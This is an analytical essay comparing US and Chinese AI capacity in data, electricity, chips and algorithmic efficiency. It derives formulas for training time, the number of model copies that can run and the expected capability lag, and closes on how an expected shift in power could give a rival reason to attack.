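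A collection of tasks can therefore lose most of its value as the model improves. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, GLM-5, an open-weight model from Z.ai, solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, and its average score stayed flat. A collection of 10,000 such tasks would contain at most 4,500 that were useful to the model. A weaker rival might still benefit from buying the tasks that the leader no longer learns from. Rivals can also commission their own tasks, or obtain solutions by distillation.

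Records of people using deployed models are the hardest stock for a rival to get without users of its own. A developer can count sessions, but those with a clear outcome, such as a program that passed its tests, are more useful. The records also go out of date quickly. The method that Chen and colleagues describe works best on attempts by the current version of the model, and their experiments on GLM-5 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models allowed attempts no more than 16 training steps old. Last year's conversations are far too old for this method, but they still show what people want from a model, and a developer can turn those requests into new tasks.

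### Whether China has a data lead

The usual argument for a Chinese data lead is that China has a huge population, extensive surveillance and a government that treats data as a strategic asset. Qian replies that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and that platforms such as WeChat and Rednote block outside crawlers. Chinese companies also have little incentive to share data, so although Tencent might use data from WeChat, which it owns, that doesn't help DeepSeek.

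Even a developer with access to all the closed platforms might not gain much. If usable text follows the same proportions as web content, the open Chinese web holds about 3 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens. Suppose the closed platforms hold ten times as much. A developer with access to all of that text would have about 11% more, enough to postpone a shortage by five weeks if its needs were growing by 200% a year.

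Surveillance records are a poor measure for another reason. Yaqiu Wang, interviewed by Lawfare, agreed that people in central Beijing are on camera almost constantly, but said it was hard to tell how many cameras China has. Even a reliable count would be of little help, because the footage can improve face recognition and crowd tracking but contains no worked solutions to problems in software or science.

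Those solutions matter more as developers spend more on post-training. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training grows from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training shrinks from 67% to 7%. The estimate comes from outside the two companies and is partly a forecast. The shares also don't show how fast total compute has grown. If the total grew tenfold, from 100 units to 1,000, pre-training would have gone from 67 units to 70 and post-training from 5 to 550. Tenfold is probably too low, because OpenAI's power capacity alone rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 1.9 GW in 2025, according to an investor memo that Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Developers therefore still need the public web about as much as before, but most of the new compute needs specialised data.

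Other evidence supports the direction of this shift, though not its exact size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* finds that until about September 2024 most language models used 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. SemiAnalysis's shares for early 2024 give a ratio of only 13 to 1, possibly because they cover two companies' total compute, while Epoch's figure covers the training of individual models. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training.

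China looks weaker in specialised data. Qian says the country's post-training data industry is at a very early stage and notes that Chinese developers still buy specialised datasets. The newsletter Gradient Flow argues that they rely too much on distillation instead of investing in their own data supply. A former ByteDance engineer, quoted in Index.vn's *Former ByteDance engineer says China's AI industry remains far behind the US*, also complains of lower-quality training data, although he speaks mainly from experience at one company.

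The case against a Chinese data lead is therefore sound for language models, but it doesn't extend to robots. According to Asia Times, the Chinese company Unitree has made more than 5,000 humanoid robots, and large Chinese carmakers are testing such robots on assembly lines. If those companies record what the robots do, they will have data on physical work that nobody can collect from the web. This possible advantage comes from China's factories and has little to do with its population or cameras.

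### How use turns into data and money

Deploying a capable model adds to a developer's reserves of data. The model attracts users, their work shows where the model fails, and the developer makes tasks from those failures to train a better one. A developer with more users should therefore extend its lead.

So far the effect of user data seems weaker than this account suggests. China probably has more users of generative AI than the United States, yet its models are behind. The kind of use may explain part of this, since a programmer's session with an agent often ends in a test that the code passes or fails, while a casual question produces no such result. But the American companies haven't pulled far ahead either. The newsletter Interconnects notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have vastly more resources than the makers of open models, but that research compute, purchased data and user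 data seem to yield only "relatively fine margins". It suggests that diminishing returns to compute may be the cause. Distillation could also hide some of the benefit of user data by passing it on to rivals.

The feedback through money is easier to measure. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion, or 66% of its $16.3 billion revenue, left in the first half of 2026 after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. It spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Revenue from users therefore covered that compute, although the company still made an operating loss.

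American developers have a strong advantage in revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But more revenue would help the Chinese companies less while they can't buy the best chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but chip bans were (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

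Serving users can also leave less compute for research in the short run. Anthropic uses one pool of compute for all its work and has had more demand than it can meet. In March 2025 ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour because of a craze for its images. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* reports that OpenAI borrowed computing capacity from its research division and delayed new features. An assessor who counts user data as a gain should subtract the research that a developer gives up to serve those users.

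### Generation, spare capacity and connected power

A country's electricity supply can mean three different quantities. Generation is the energy its power stations produce in a year. Spare capacity is what they could still supply at a particular place and hour after meeting everyone else's demand. Connected power is what a finished data centre can draw, and it is the only one of the three available to run chips.

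China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, so the lead overstates how much AI developers could get. She also objects that China has less electricity per person, but this point is weaker because a data centre needs a spare gigawatt, whatever the national average.

China's recent growth in generating capacity is better evidence of spare capacity. Asia Times reports that China added 540 GW in 2025. Power stations average less than their rated output over a year, and wind and solar plants much less, but even at 20% the new plants would supply 108 GW. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the whole world to add 20 GW of data centres in 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *SemiAnalysis創辦人揭AI產業真相！*. China's 2025 additions could therefore power about five times as much data-centre capacity, if developers had the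 chips and the grid could carry the electricity to the right places.

Planned data-centre capacity takes time to connect to power. SemiAnalysis visited a planned 800-megawatt (MW) campus in Inner Mongolia where builders had completed 120 MW within a year. American plans also run well ahead of connected power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, but its memo describes more than 8 GW of identified capacity and a plan for 30 GW by 2030.

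Asia Times expects US data centres' electricity demand to roughly double by 2030, to about 9% of the national total. Patel names energy supply as the greatest limit on building data centres, ahead of political regulation and construction permits. SemiAnalysis considers a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to the American build-out. It regards 2027 as largely settled, so a freeze would mainly affect 2028.

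American developers can avoid part of the delay by generating their own electricity. Patel expects about half of the new power for data centres to come from on-site generators, some converted from train, ship and lorry engines. This power may cost more, but chips are so expensive that the price of electricity matters little. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel puts the cost of renting a gigawatt of computing at $10–13 billion a year. Using a gigawatt continuously for a year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $0.9 billion at an assumed 10 cents each. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the rent by only 7–9%. China's cheap power is a limited advantage for the same reason, although it saves more for developers with inefficient chips.

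Even power that is already connected may not suit the newest chips. In *From Fab To Token*, Nanos says typical server racks drew 9 kilowatts (kW) before AI chips became common. Nvidia's 72-chip racks are going from 130 kW to 190–200 kW, and Nanos expects 600 kW racks by the end of 2027. These racks need a different electrical system, so the owner of an older building may have to rebuild it before using its full power supply.

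### What one gigawatt can run

The number of chips that a connected gigawatt can run is

chips = connected power / (power per chip × overhead),

where power per chip includes its share of the server and network, and overhead covers cooling and other losses. Assume that overhead adds 20%. A Blackwell rack at 130 kW uses 1.81 kW per chip, or 2.17 kW with cooling. For Huawei, we can work backwards from Epoch's study of the Horinger data centre. Its figures imply about 1.6 kW for a 910C, if nearly all the computing power there comes from that chip, and 1.78 kW for a 950DT.

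| Chip | Power per chip with cooling | Chips per GW | Computing power per GW (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.17 kW | 460,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.9 kW | 520,000 | 400,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2.1 kW | 470,000 | 230,000 |

A gigawatt runs roughly the same number of Blackwell, 910C or 950DT chips, but the Blackwell chips have about three times the rated computing power of the 910Cs and five times that of the 950DTs. The gap may differ when the chips serve users, since these ratings don't include memory speed.

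We can check the method against OpenAI. Epoch converts the company's 1.9 GW into about 1.7 million H100e, or roughly 900,000 per gigawatt. With the same overhead, a gigawatt of H100s alone would give about 570,000, so OpenAI's figure is plausible for a mixture of older chips and Blackwells.

To match one gigawatt of Blackwells, a Chinese developer would need 2.9 GW of power and about 1.5 million 910Cs. The extra 1.9 GW is less than 0.4% of the capacity China added in 2025. The chips are a much greater problem, because 1.5 million is more than twice the number of 910Cs China had acquired by the end of that year.

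### Finding the scarcer input

An assessor can test whether a resource matters now by asking what would change if an actor had 10% more of it and the same amount of everything else. An actor with 300,000 chips and enough connected power for 400,000 would gain nothing from 10% more power, but with 10% more chips it could run 330,000. The assessor can often tell which resource matters by looking for idle ones, such as chips in a warehouse or empty racks in a finished building.

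By this test, China is short of chips, not electricity. Ostrovsky reports that American export rules announced in January 2026 could have let Chinese companies buy 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, though Chinese customs officials initially blocked them. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips would have raised the computing power inside China by more than 40%. Assuming each draws as much power as an H100, they would have needed about 1.6 GW with cooling, which China could easily spare. Electricity could become the limit only after a much larger increase in chips, and China's rapid expansion of its grid would then be an advantage.

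In the United States, chips may replace data centres and their power as the tighter limit within two years. A SemiAnalysis study from October 2026 is titled "The Shortage Could Move to Chips", which implies that data centres and their power had been the tighter limit until then. Nanos already considers TSMC's chip output the main constraint, and forecasts that finished data centres will be waiting for chips by the end of 2028. Both forecasts come from the same firm, and a permit freeze could prove them wrong. If they are right, extra American power capacity counts for much less in a forecast for 2028 than in an assessment of today.

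The test needs more care when applied to data, because better data can partly replace chips. In the experiment on GLM-5, the part of the system that updates the model spent 74% of its time waiting, partly because so many problems were too easy to teach the model anything. Replacing those problems with suitable ones could have produced about twice as many useful groups of attempts on the same chips. Suitable problems were scarcer than chips in that experiment, and a developer in the same position would benefit immediately from buying or writing more problems of this kind.

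More public text would help much less today, since compute for pre-training has probably grown slowly, but this could change too. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, predicts that a leading model in 2028 will need about four times as much pre-training data as exists, and one in 2031 will need 15 times as much. If so, an actor that only adds chips will gain less and less from pre-training, and private text that looks unimportant now could give its owner an advantage by the end of the decade.

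## Estimating how fast reserves become capability

Chips give an actor no capability until it uses them to train or run a model. An assessor can estimate what a stock of chips will yield by working out how long a training run takes, how many copies of the finished model can work at once, and how far behind an actor with fewer chips should be. The arithmetic is simple, but developers rarely publish the figures it needs, so the accuracy of the results depends on the assessor's assumptions.

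### How long a training run takes

Rearranged to give time, the formula for the operations in a training run is

t = C / (N × r × u),

where C is the total operations, N the chips, r their rated speed and u the utilisation, the share of that speed achieved. Take a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s. Assume a rated speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is about right for 16-bit numbers, and a utilisation of 40%. The chips then perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second and finish in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. A million chips would finish in about 14.5 days, if the developer could keep them all equally busy.

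Utilisation is the easiest of these figures to get wrong. It tends to fall in larger clusters, where chips spend more time waiting for one another, and in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. At 20% utilisation, the run would take 289 days. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, would need about 179 days at 40%, but 286 days if Huawei's less reliable software reduced utilisation to 25%.

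Better methods can shorten a run as much as more chips can. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model at 4 × 10^24 operations and gives a guess of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's earlier o1. On 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the R1 run would last 12 days and the o1 run 116 days.

The main run is only part of the conversion time. A developer first has to run experiments to learn which methods work, and after the main run it has to post-train and test the model. If the experiments take 90 days, post-training 60 and testing 30, the whole process lasts 325 days with 100,000 chips and about 195 with a million, so ten times the chips shorten it by 40%, not 90%. More chips would also speed up the experiments and post-training, but not tenfold, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

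Copying a rival doesn't remove these stages. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A small academic team working from limited public information needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

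Developers also tend to use extra chips to train a bigger model rather than to finish the same one sooner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues for two years, the equivalent of a 5 × 10^26 operation run today will be a run of 1.25 × 10^28. That larger run would take a million H100s about a year, and 100,000 of them almost ten. A stock of chips large enough to train a frontier model today may therefore be far too small to train one in 2028.

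### How many copies the chips can run

Once the model exists, the number of copies that can work at the same time is

copies = (N × r × u) / (2 × P × s),

where P is the number of active parameters and s the number of tokens each copy produces per second. A copy here means one stream of work, such as an agent writing a program. The 2 is there because the chip performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter every time it produces a token. Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so P can be much smaller than the model's total size.

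With 100,000 H100s, a utilisation of 20% and 100 billion active parameters, the chips produce 100 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 2 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. The assumed utilisation is lower than in training because a chip running a model often waits for data from memory. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed for long documents, so the number of copies would be lower for agents that have to process a lot of text at once. The number would be higher for a model with fewer active parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion, so the same chips could run about 5.4 million copies of it.

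OpenAI probably had roughly 870,000 H100e for serving customers at the end of 2025, enough to run about 17 million copies on the same assumptions. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around one billion, which means about one copy for every 57 users. Not everyone uses it at once, but this ratio helps explain why a developer with that many chips can still be short of them.

The number of copies of a model that an actor can run rises in proportion to its number of chips. An actor with a sixteenth of the leader's chips could run 125,000 copies of the same model where the leader runs 2 million. For work that divides easily, such as searching thousands of programs for security faults, the leader would do 16 times as much in a day. Comparing the two sides' best models and stating the lag in months does not capture this advantage.

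### The lag that a compute ratio implies

To convert a ratio of computing power into an expected lag, an assessor needs to know how fast the leader's *effective* compute grows. Effective compute is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles it. If the leader has R times the follower's compute, the expected lag in years is the time in which the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of R:

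lag = ln R / ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency).

If the ratio is 16, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, then effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The lag is about 12 months. If efficiency instead improves sixfold a year, the lag is about 10 months. Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag even though both sides benefit from them, because the leader will have passed the follower's present level more recently.

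The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that the ratio stays constant, that both sides put the same share of their compute into training, and that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's at any given time.

Because the formula uses logarithms, a large error in the ratio has a smaller effect on the lag. Halving the ratio from 16 to 8 shortens the lag only from 12 months to 9. The lag also depends on how fast compute grows. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At a ratio of 16, fourfold growth with a threefold efficiency gain would give a lag of 13 months. If the leader and the follower slowed their building programmes equally, the lag in months would therefore lengthen.

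scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from a forward-looking one, which also depends on the follower's future progress. The two are equal only if both sides keep growing at the same constant rate. If a chip shortage cut the follower's growth in effective compute from 15-fold to eightfold a year, it would need 16 months to reach the leader's present level, although the leader had been at the follower's level only 12 months before. A government planning how long it can slow down needs the forward-looking figure.

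### How fast methods improve

The gain in efficiency is the least certain number in the formula. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study that found a gain of roughly two- to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, GovAI, 2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5-fold. The most heavily weighted estimate is that the compute needed to *run* a model with a given score on GPQA Diamond has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, excluding hardware improvements. The lag formula uses training efficiency, for which this estimate is a useful but imperfect proxy.

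*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a more direct approach, finding models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute and calculating the saving. The median saving is about tenfold a year, but single cases range from twofold to 400-fold, and the researchers call the method quite unreliable because they have so few cases. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a gain of 60-fold a year, the highest of the overall estimates.

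| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag with R = 16 and fivefold growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | 13 months (9 to 16) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 10 to 14 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | 10-fold (2 to 400) | 8.5 months (4 to 14) |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 60-fold | 6 months |

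The 60-fold figure would make the expected lag match the observed one almost exactly, but it is probably too high for this purpose. A reader commented on the post that benchmark tuning and contamination both increase over time, and the author accepted both as important limitations. Distillation can also inflate the figure. If a small model matches an old score because its developer trained it on a stronger model's answers, the saving looks like an improvement in algorithms. An assessor who used this estimate and then added a separate allowance for distillation would count the effect of distillation twice.

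An average over many years also hides how unevenly the gains arrive. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer that language models use now. Most of the rest came from correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Every serious developer already has both improvements, so the average is a poor guide to progress over the next two years.

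The same research finds that the gains depend on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put progress over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. For very small runs of 10^16 operations, progress could be only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, which is less than the gain from better hardware over the same period. Chinese developers train at far larger scales, but if the same method saves more in a larger run, an actor with 16 times the compute has more than 16 times the *effective* compute, and the formula understates the lag.

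### Why the observed lag is shorter

Chinese models have been about six to seven months behind the best American ones, roughly half the 12 months that the formula gives. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, something would have to make each Chinese chip worth about 3.7 chips to produce a lag of 6.5 months. The factor needed depends on how fast methods are estimated to improve, and would be less than two if they improved tenfold a year.

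Rented chips are a weak explanation because the ratio of 16 already includes them, according to ChinaTalk. Analysts could have missed some, but the missed chips would explain the whole difference only if they made up almost three-quarters of the compute available to Chinese laboratories.

A government could also shorten the lag by pooling chips in one project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had about five times China's advanced chips in 2024. In its scenario, China begins to concentrate its compute in 2026 and puts 10% of the world total into a single national effort, while the largest American company has 15–20%. The ratio between the two largest projects would then be only 1.5 to 2, and the formula would give a lag of two to three months. But the leading Chinese models of 2026 still came from separate companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and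 Z.ai, so pooling is more a reason to expect a shorter lag in future than an explanation of the present one.

Copied methods and published research explain less than they seem to, because the formula already assumes that the follower gets the leader's methods without delay. If Chinese developers were half a year late in adopting each improvement, the expected lag would be almost 15 months. Copying keeps the lag near 12 months but can't by itself bring it down to six. Epoch AI makes the related objection that ideas travel in both directions. American companies read Chinese papers, and open-weight models are especially easy to learn from.

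Copying could still help the follower more if it let the follower skip failed experiments. Suppose the leader uses 80% of its research compute for experiments and the follower uses only 50%. The follower then puts 50% into final training, compared with the leader's 20%, which reduces the ratio for training from 16 to 6.4 and the expected lag to about 8 months. This would explain most of the discrepancy. However, the heavy spending on experiments by MiniMax and Zhipu suggests the real saving is smaller.

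Distillation is the explanation with the most support. 80,000 Hours cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is very close to the missing factor of 3.7. The institute based its estimate mainly on distillation experiments with DeepSeek-R1, not on the size of the discrepancy, so the agreement is some evidence for this explanation. Epoch AI guesses more cautiously that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times". Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

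*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a machine-learning blogger, accepts that training on a frontier model's output gives a developer a good start, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. The lag alone isn't enough to settle the question, because the formula's margin of error is large enough to hide much of distillation's effect.

For policy, the sources of the lag matter as much as its length. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, an essay on slowing American AI down, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States. If the United States cut off what China derives from it, the observed lag would be a poor forecast, and the formula's 10 to 14 months would be a better starting point.

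### When extra compute stops giving an advantage

If one developer trails another by a constant number of months, the gap in their performance can still shrink, stay the same or grow. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out which happens for different measures of performance. They compare a developer that increases its spending exponentially with one that has a fixed budget. In their illustration, hardware improves 1.36-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold for both developers, so the fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year. The other developer also triples its spending every year, so its effective compute grows 11.4-fold.

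The gap eventually disappears if the measure of performance has a ceiling, and normally lasts if it doesn't. A score on a fixed test, for example, can't exceed 100%, so the richer developer approaches that limit first and the poorer one follows. For measures that grow smoothly enough, the exact condition for the gap to disappear is that performance grows more slowly than log(log C), an extremely slow-growing function of effective compute C. Fogelson and colleagues call measures on which the poorer developer catches up "meek", after the meek who inherit the earth, and the others "mighty".

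The same capability can be either, depending on how the assessor measures it. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They assume that the horizon doubles every seven months for the richer developer and start both developers at the same level in March 2023. Their assumptions give these results:

| Date | Time horizon, growing budget | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on a one-hour task, growing budget | Success on a one-hour task, fixed budget |
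|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | 6 hours | 1 hour | 83% | 49% |
| Start of 2030 | 318 hours | 8 hours | 99% | 86% |
| Spring 2033 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | Nearly 100% | 97% |

On the one-hour task, the gap is widest in autumn 2026, at 34 percentage points, and falls to less than three by 2033. Over the same period, the gap in time horizon grows from about five hours to more than 14,000. The curves are illustrations, not forecasts. Progress has already been faster than they show, since METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026.

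Both pairs of columns describe the same two developers, with the same lag between them. The developer with a fixed budget advances about 55% as fast as the other, so by 2033 it is four and a half years behind on either measure. This lag matters little to an official who only wants a model that can reliably do one-hour tasks, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to automate projects that take a team several years.

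The comparison overstates China's difficulty because China's AI budget isn't fixed. If American and Chinese compute grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 16 and the lag in months would stay the same. The gap on a fixed test would still disappear. The gap would stay constant on a scale that rises with the logarithm of compute, as Fogelson and colleagues say underlying capability does, and it would keep growing when measured by time horizon.

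Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's errors takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A leader with 16 times the follower's training compute would therefore have an error rate about a third lower. Users would see the difference if the follower's model failed 10% of the time and the leader's 6.5%, but few would notice it if the rates were 0.1% and 0.065%. Even at those low rates, an agent that has to get thousands of steps right in a row could do tasks about one and a half times as long with the leader's model.

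This affects what export controls can achieve. Some dangers depend on whether a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A rival with less compute will eventually cross that threshold as hardware and methods improve, so controls only delay it. Other capabilities, such as how many targets a cyber force can attack or how quickly it adapts to defenders, have no obvious ceiling, so extra compute can keep producing an advantage.

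Competition can also make a small difference decisive. When a government awards a contract to the best model, the winner gets the whole contract, even if the runner-up is only slightly worse. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such contests from their theorems because the result depends on both competitors' performance.

Their conclusions about catching up also concern the long run. A gap can grow for years before it closes, and a crisis could come while it is still growing. In their example, the gap grows until 2026. The poorer developer catches up only because progress in hardware and algorithms reaches everyone. If the leader kept its best methods secret, catching up would take longer. If AI revenue stopped covering ever larger training runs, the leader would have to slow its spending, and the gap in compute might shrink.

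### Whether automated research would widen the lead

The lag formula assumes that both sides' methods improve at the same rate. That may not hold once AI systems do much of the research. The leader could then use its extra chips to run more automated researchers, whose discoveries would make its chips more productive.

Tadepalli examines whether this process could sustain itself, with AI progress speeding up while compute and the number of human researchers stay constant. For that to happen, AI has to improve fast enough in both capability, which Tadepalli defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the research output that each unit of compute produces on those tasks.

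Neither greater efficiency nor a wider range of tasks is enough alone. If AI becomes extremely fast at the tasks it can do but can't do the others, the work still has to wait for people to finish those. If it can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the developer has to divide the same chips among more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

For each condition, Tadepalli compares the speed of improvement with the growth of research effort, and the result has to exceed one. For efficiency, it is

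yearly growth in efficiency / yearly growth in research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07,

with both rates in logarithms. In plain numbers, each doubling of accumulated research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when the process needs slightly more than a doubling to keep speeding up. Research effort has to keep rising because the easiest discoveries come first.

The calculation for capability starts from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. About 46% of the growth in the horizon comes from better software and the rest from more compute. After allowing for how far AI work can replace human work, the result is 3.45. This is well above one, so efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle.

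The data cannot support a firm conclusion. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49% of them. That share depends on the ranges chosen for each value, so it is not the probability that both conditions hold. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws. The process never sustained itself in draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency estimates, but it did in 85% of draws with the fastest fifth. Uncertainty about efficiency is therefore the main obstacle to judging whether automated research will compound, and it also makes the expected lag hard to calculate.

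Tadepalli models a single developer, but the growth equation can show what happens to a lead. Suppose two developers start with the same methods, automate all their research and keep every discovery to themselves. If the returns r are below one, the ratio of their effective compute tends in the long run towards

R^(1 / (1 − r)).

With R = 16 and r = 0.5, the leader's advantage grows from 16-fold to 256-fold. With r = 0.2, it only doubles, to 32-fold. If r is above one, the advantage grows without limit. A compute lead can therefore widen a great deal even if research never becomes self-sustaining.

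Leaks change this result. If each discovery reaches the follower at once, the ratio stays at 16, and the lag in months falls because both sides progress faster. For example, if automated research raised both sides' yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 30-fold, the expected lag would fall from 12 months to less than seven. The AI Futures Project expects secrets to keep leaking, as staff change employers and researchers learn about a model by using it or reading what its developer publishes. Governments could tighten security, but researchers might resign if they were confined to a guarded base without telephones.

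In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains from using AI in AI research as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected them to become decisive within a few years, when the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. More recent evidence suggests that the effect is growing. tilmanr and Schaeffer cite METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research as one sign that advanced AI may arrive sooner than people had thought. Anthropic's staff have also divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how automated each one is. But Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only aggregate shares, so outsiders can't use the ratings to test the model.

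The strongest reason to expect a smaller effect is that researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to generate them. Tadepalli leaves this limit out of the model. The AI Futures Project includes it in an older forecast and finds that a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human ones, would speed up progress only 25-fold. The limit slows the leader but doesn't help the follower catch up. If progress depends mainly on how many experiments each side can run, the side with more chips keeps its advantage, and a follower with more scientists but fewer chips gains little from them.

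Even a modest acceleration in research would turn the same lag in months into a larger gap in capability. If the leader automated its research first and doubled its pace, it would make 13 months' worth of progress at the old rate before a follower 6.5 months behind could automate its own. At 25 times the old pace, it would make more than 13 years' worth.

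## When a lead gives a rival reason to attack

If automated research can turn a lead of months into a lead of years, a rival that can still interfere may not want to wait. Its reason to attack depends mainly on how much it expects the balance of power to change, and much less on the size of the lead today. Reserves of compute and data can therefore alarm a rival more than deployed capability does, because they suggest what the leader will be able to do later. Even so, an attack would usually do the attacker more harm than it prevented, especially if the other side has nuclear weapons.

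### Why an expected change in power can lead to war

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would nearly always prefer some peaceful division to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason he gave is that they have private information about their own strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous once it is strong, but no higher authority can hold it to that promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and treats the commitment problem as more serious.

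Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned the argument into a general condition. Two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)],

where M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state could secure by fighting in period t, B is the value of all present and future benefits, and δ is the weight that the states give to a benefit one period later. The left side measures how much the rising state's prospects in a war improve within one period. The right side is the surplus the two states would share by not fighting. The most that the rising state can credibly offer is everything there is to divide, less what it will be able to take by force next period. If the declining state can get more than that by fighting now, no credible offer will satisfy it.

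The condition becomes much simpler if both states care about the future almost as much as the present. Let the rising state's chance of winning a war increase by Δ, and let war destroy a fraction d of what is at stake. The declining state then prefers to fight if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

An expected rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, but the rise has to exceed 25 points if war would destroy a fifth. If war would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough, because a probability can't increase by more than 100 points.

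This formula does not include the rising state's present chance of winning, so a rise from 10% to 25% gives the other side the same reason to fight as a rise from 50% to 65%. A lead that both sides expect to stay constant gives neither a reason for a preventive attack, however large it is.

Speed also matters, because a slow change gives the rising state time to compensate the declining one. Suppose both states value a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now, war destroys a tenth of the stakes, and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 40% to 70%. If the change happens within a year, the declining state can expect 54% of the total by fighting now but at most 43% by waiting, even if it receives everything in the first year. If the same change takes ten years at a steady pace, a peaceful deal can give the declining state up to 64%, so it has no reason to fight.

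Some bargains also change the balance of power. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the ground has an advantage in the next war. Advanced chips are similar, since a state that gives some up will be weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon showed that states can still avoid war through a series of small concessions if each one changes the balance only slightly. Powell adds that bargaining can fail where the balance jumps, as it might when one side gains a mountain pass. If AI capability rises smoothly with computing power, two governments could keep adjusting their deal. But if research suddenly began to sustain itself beyond some level, the agreement just before that level would be the hardest to keep.

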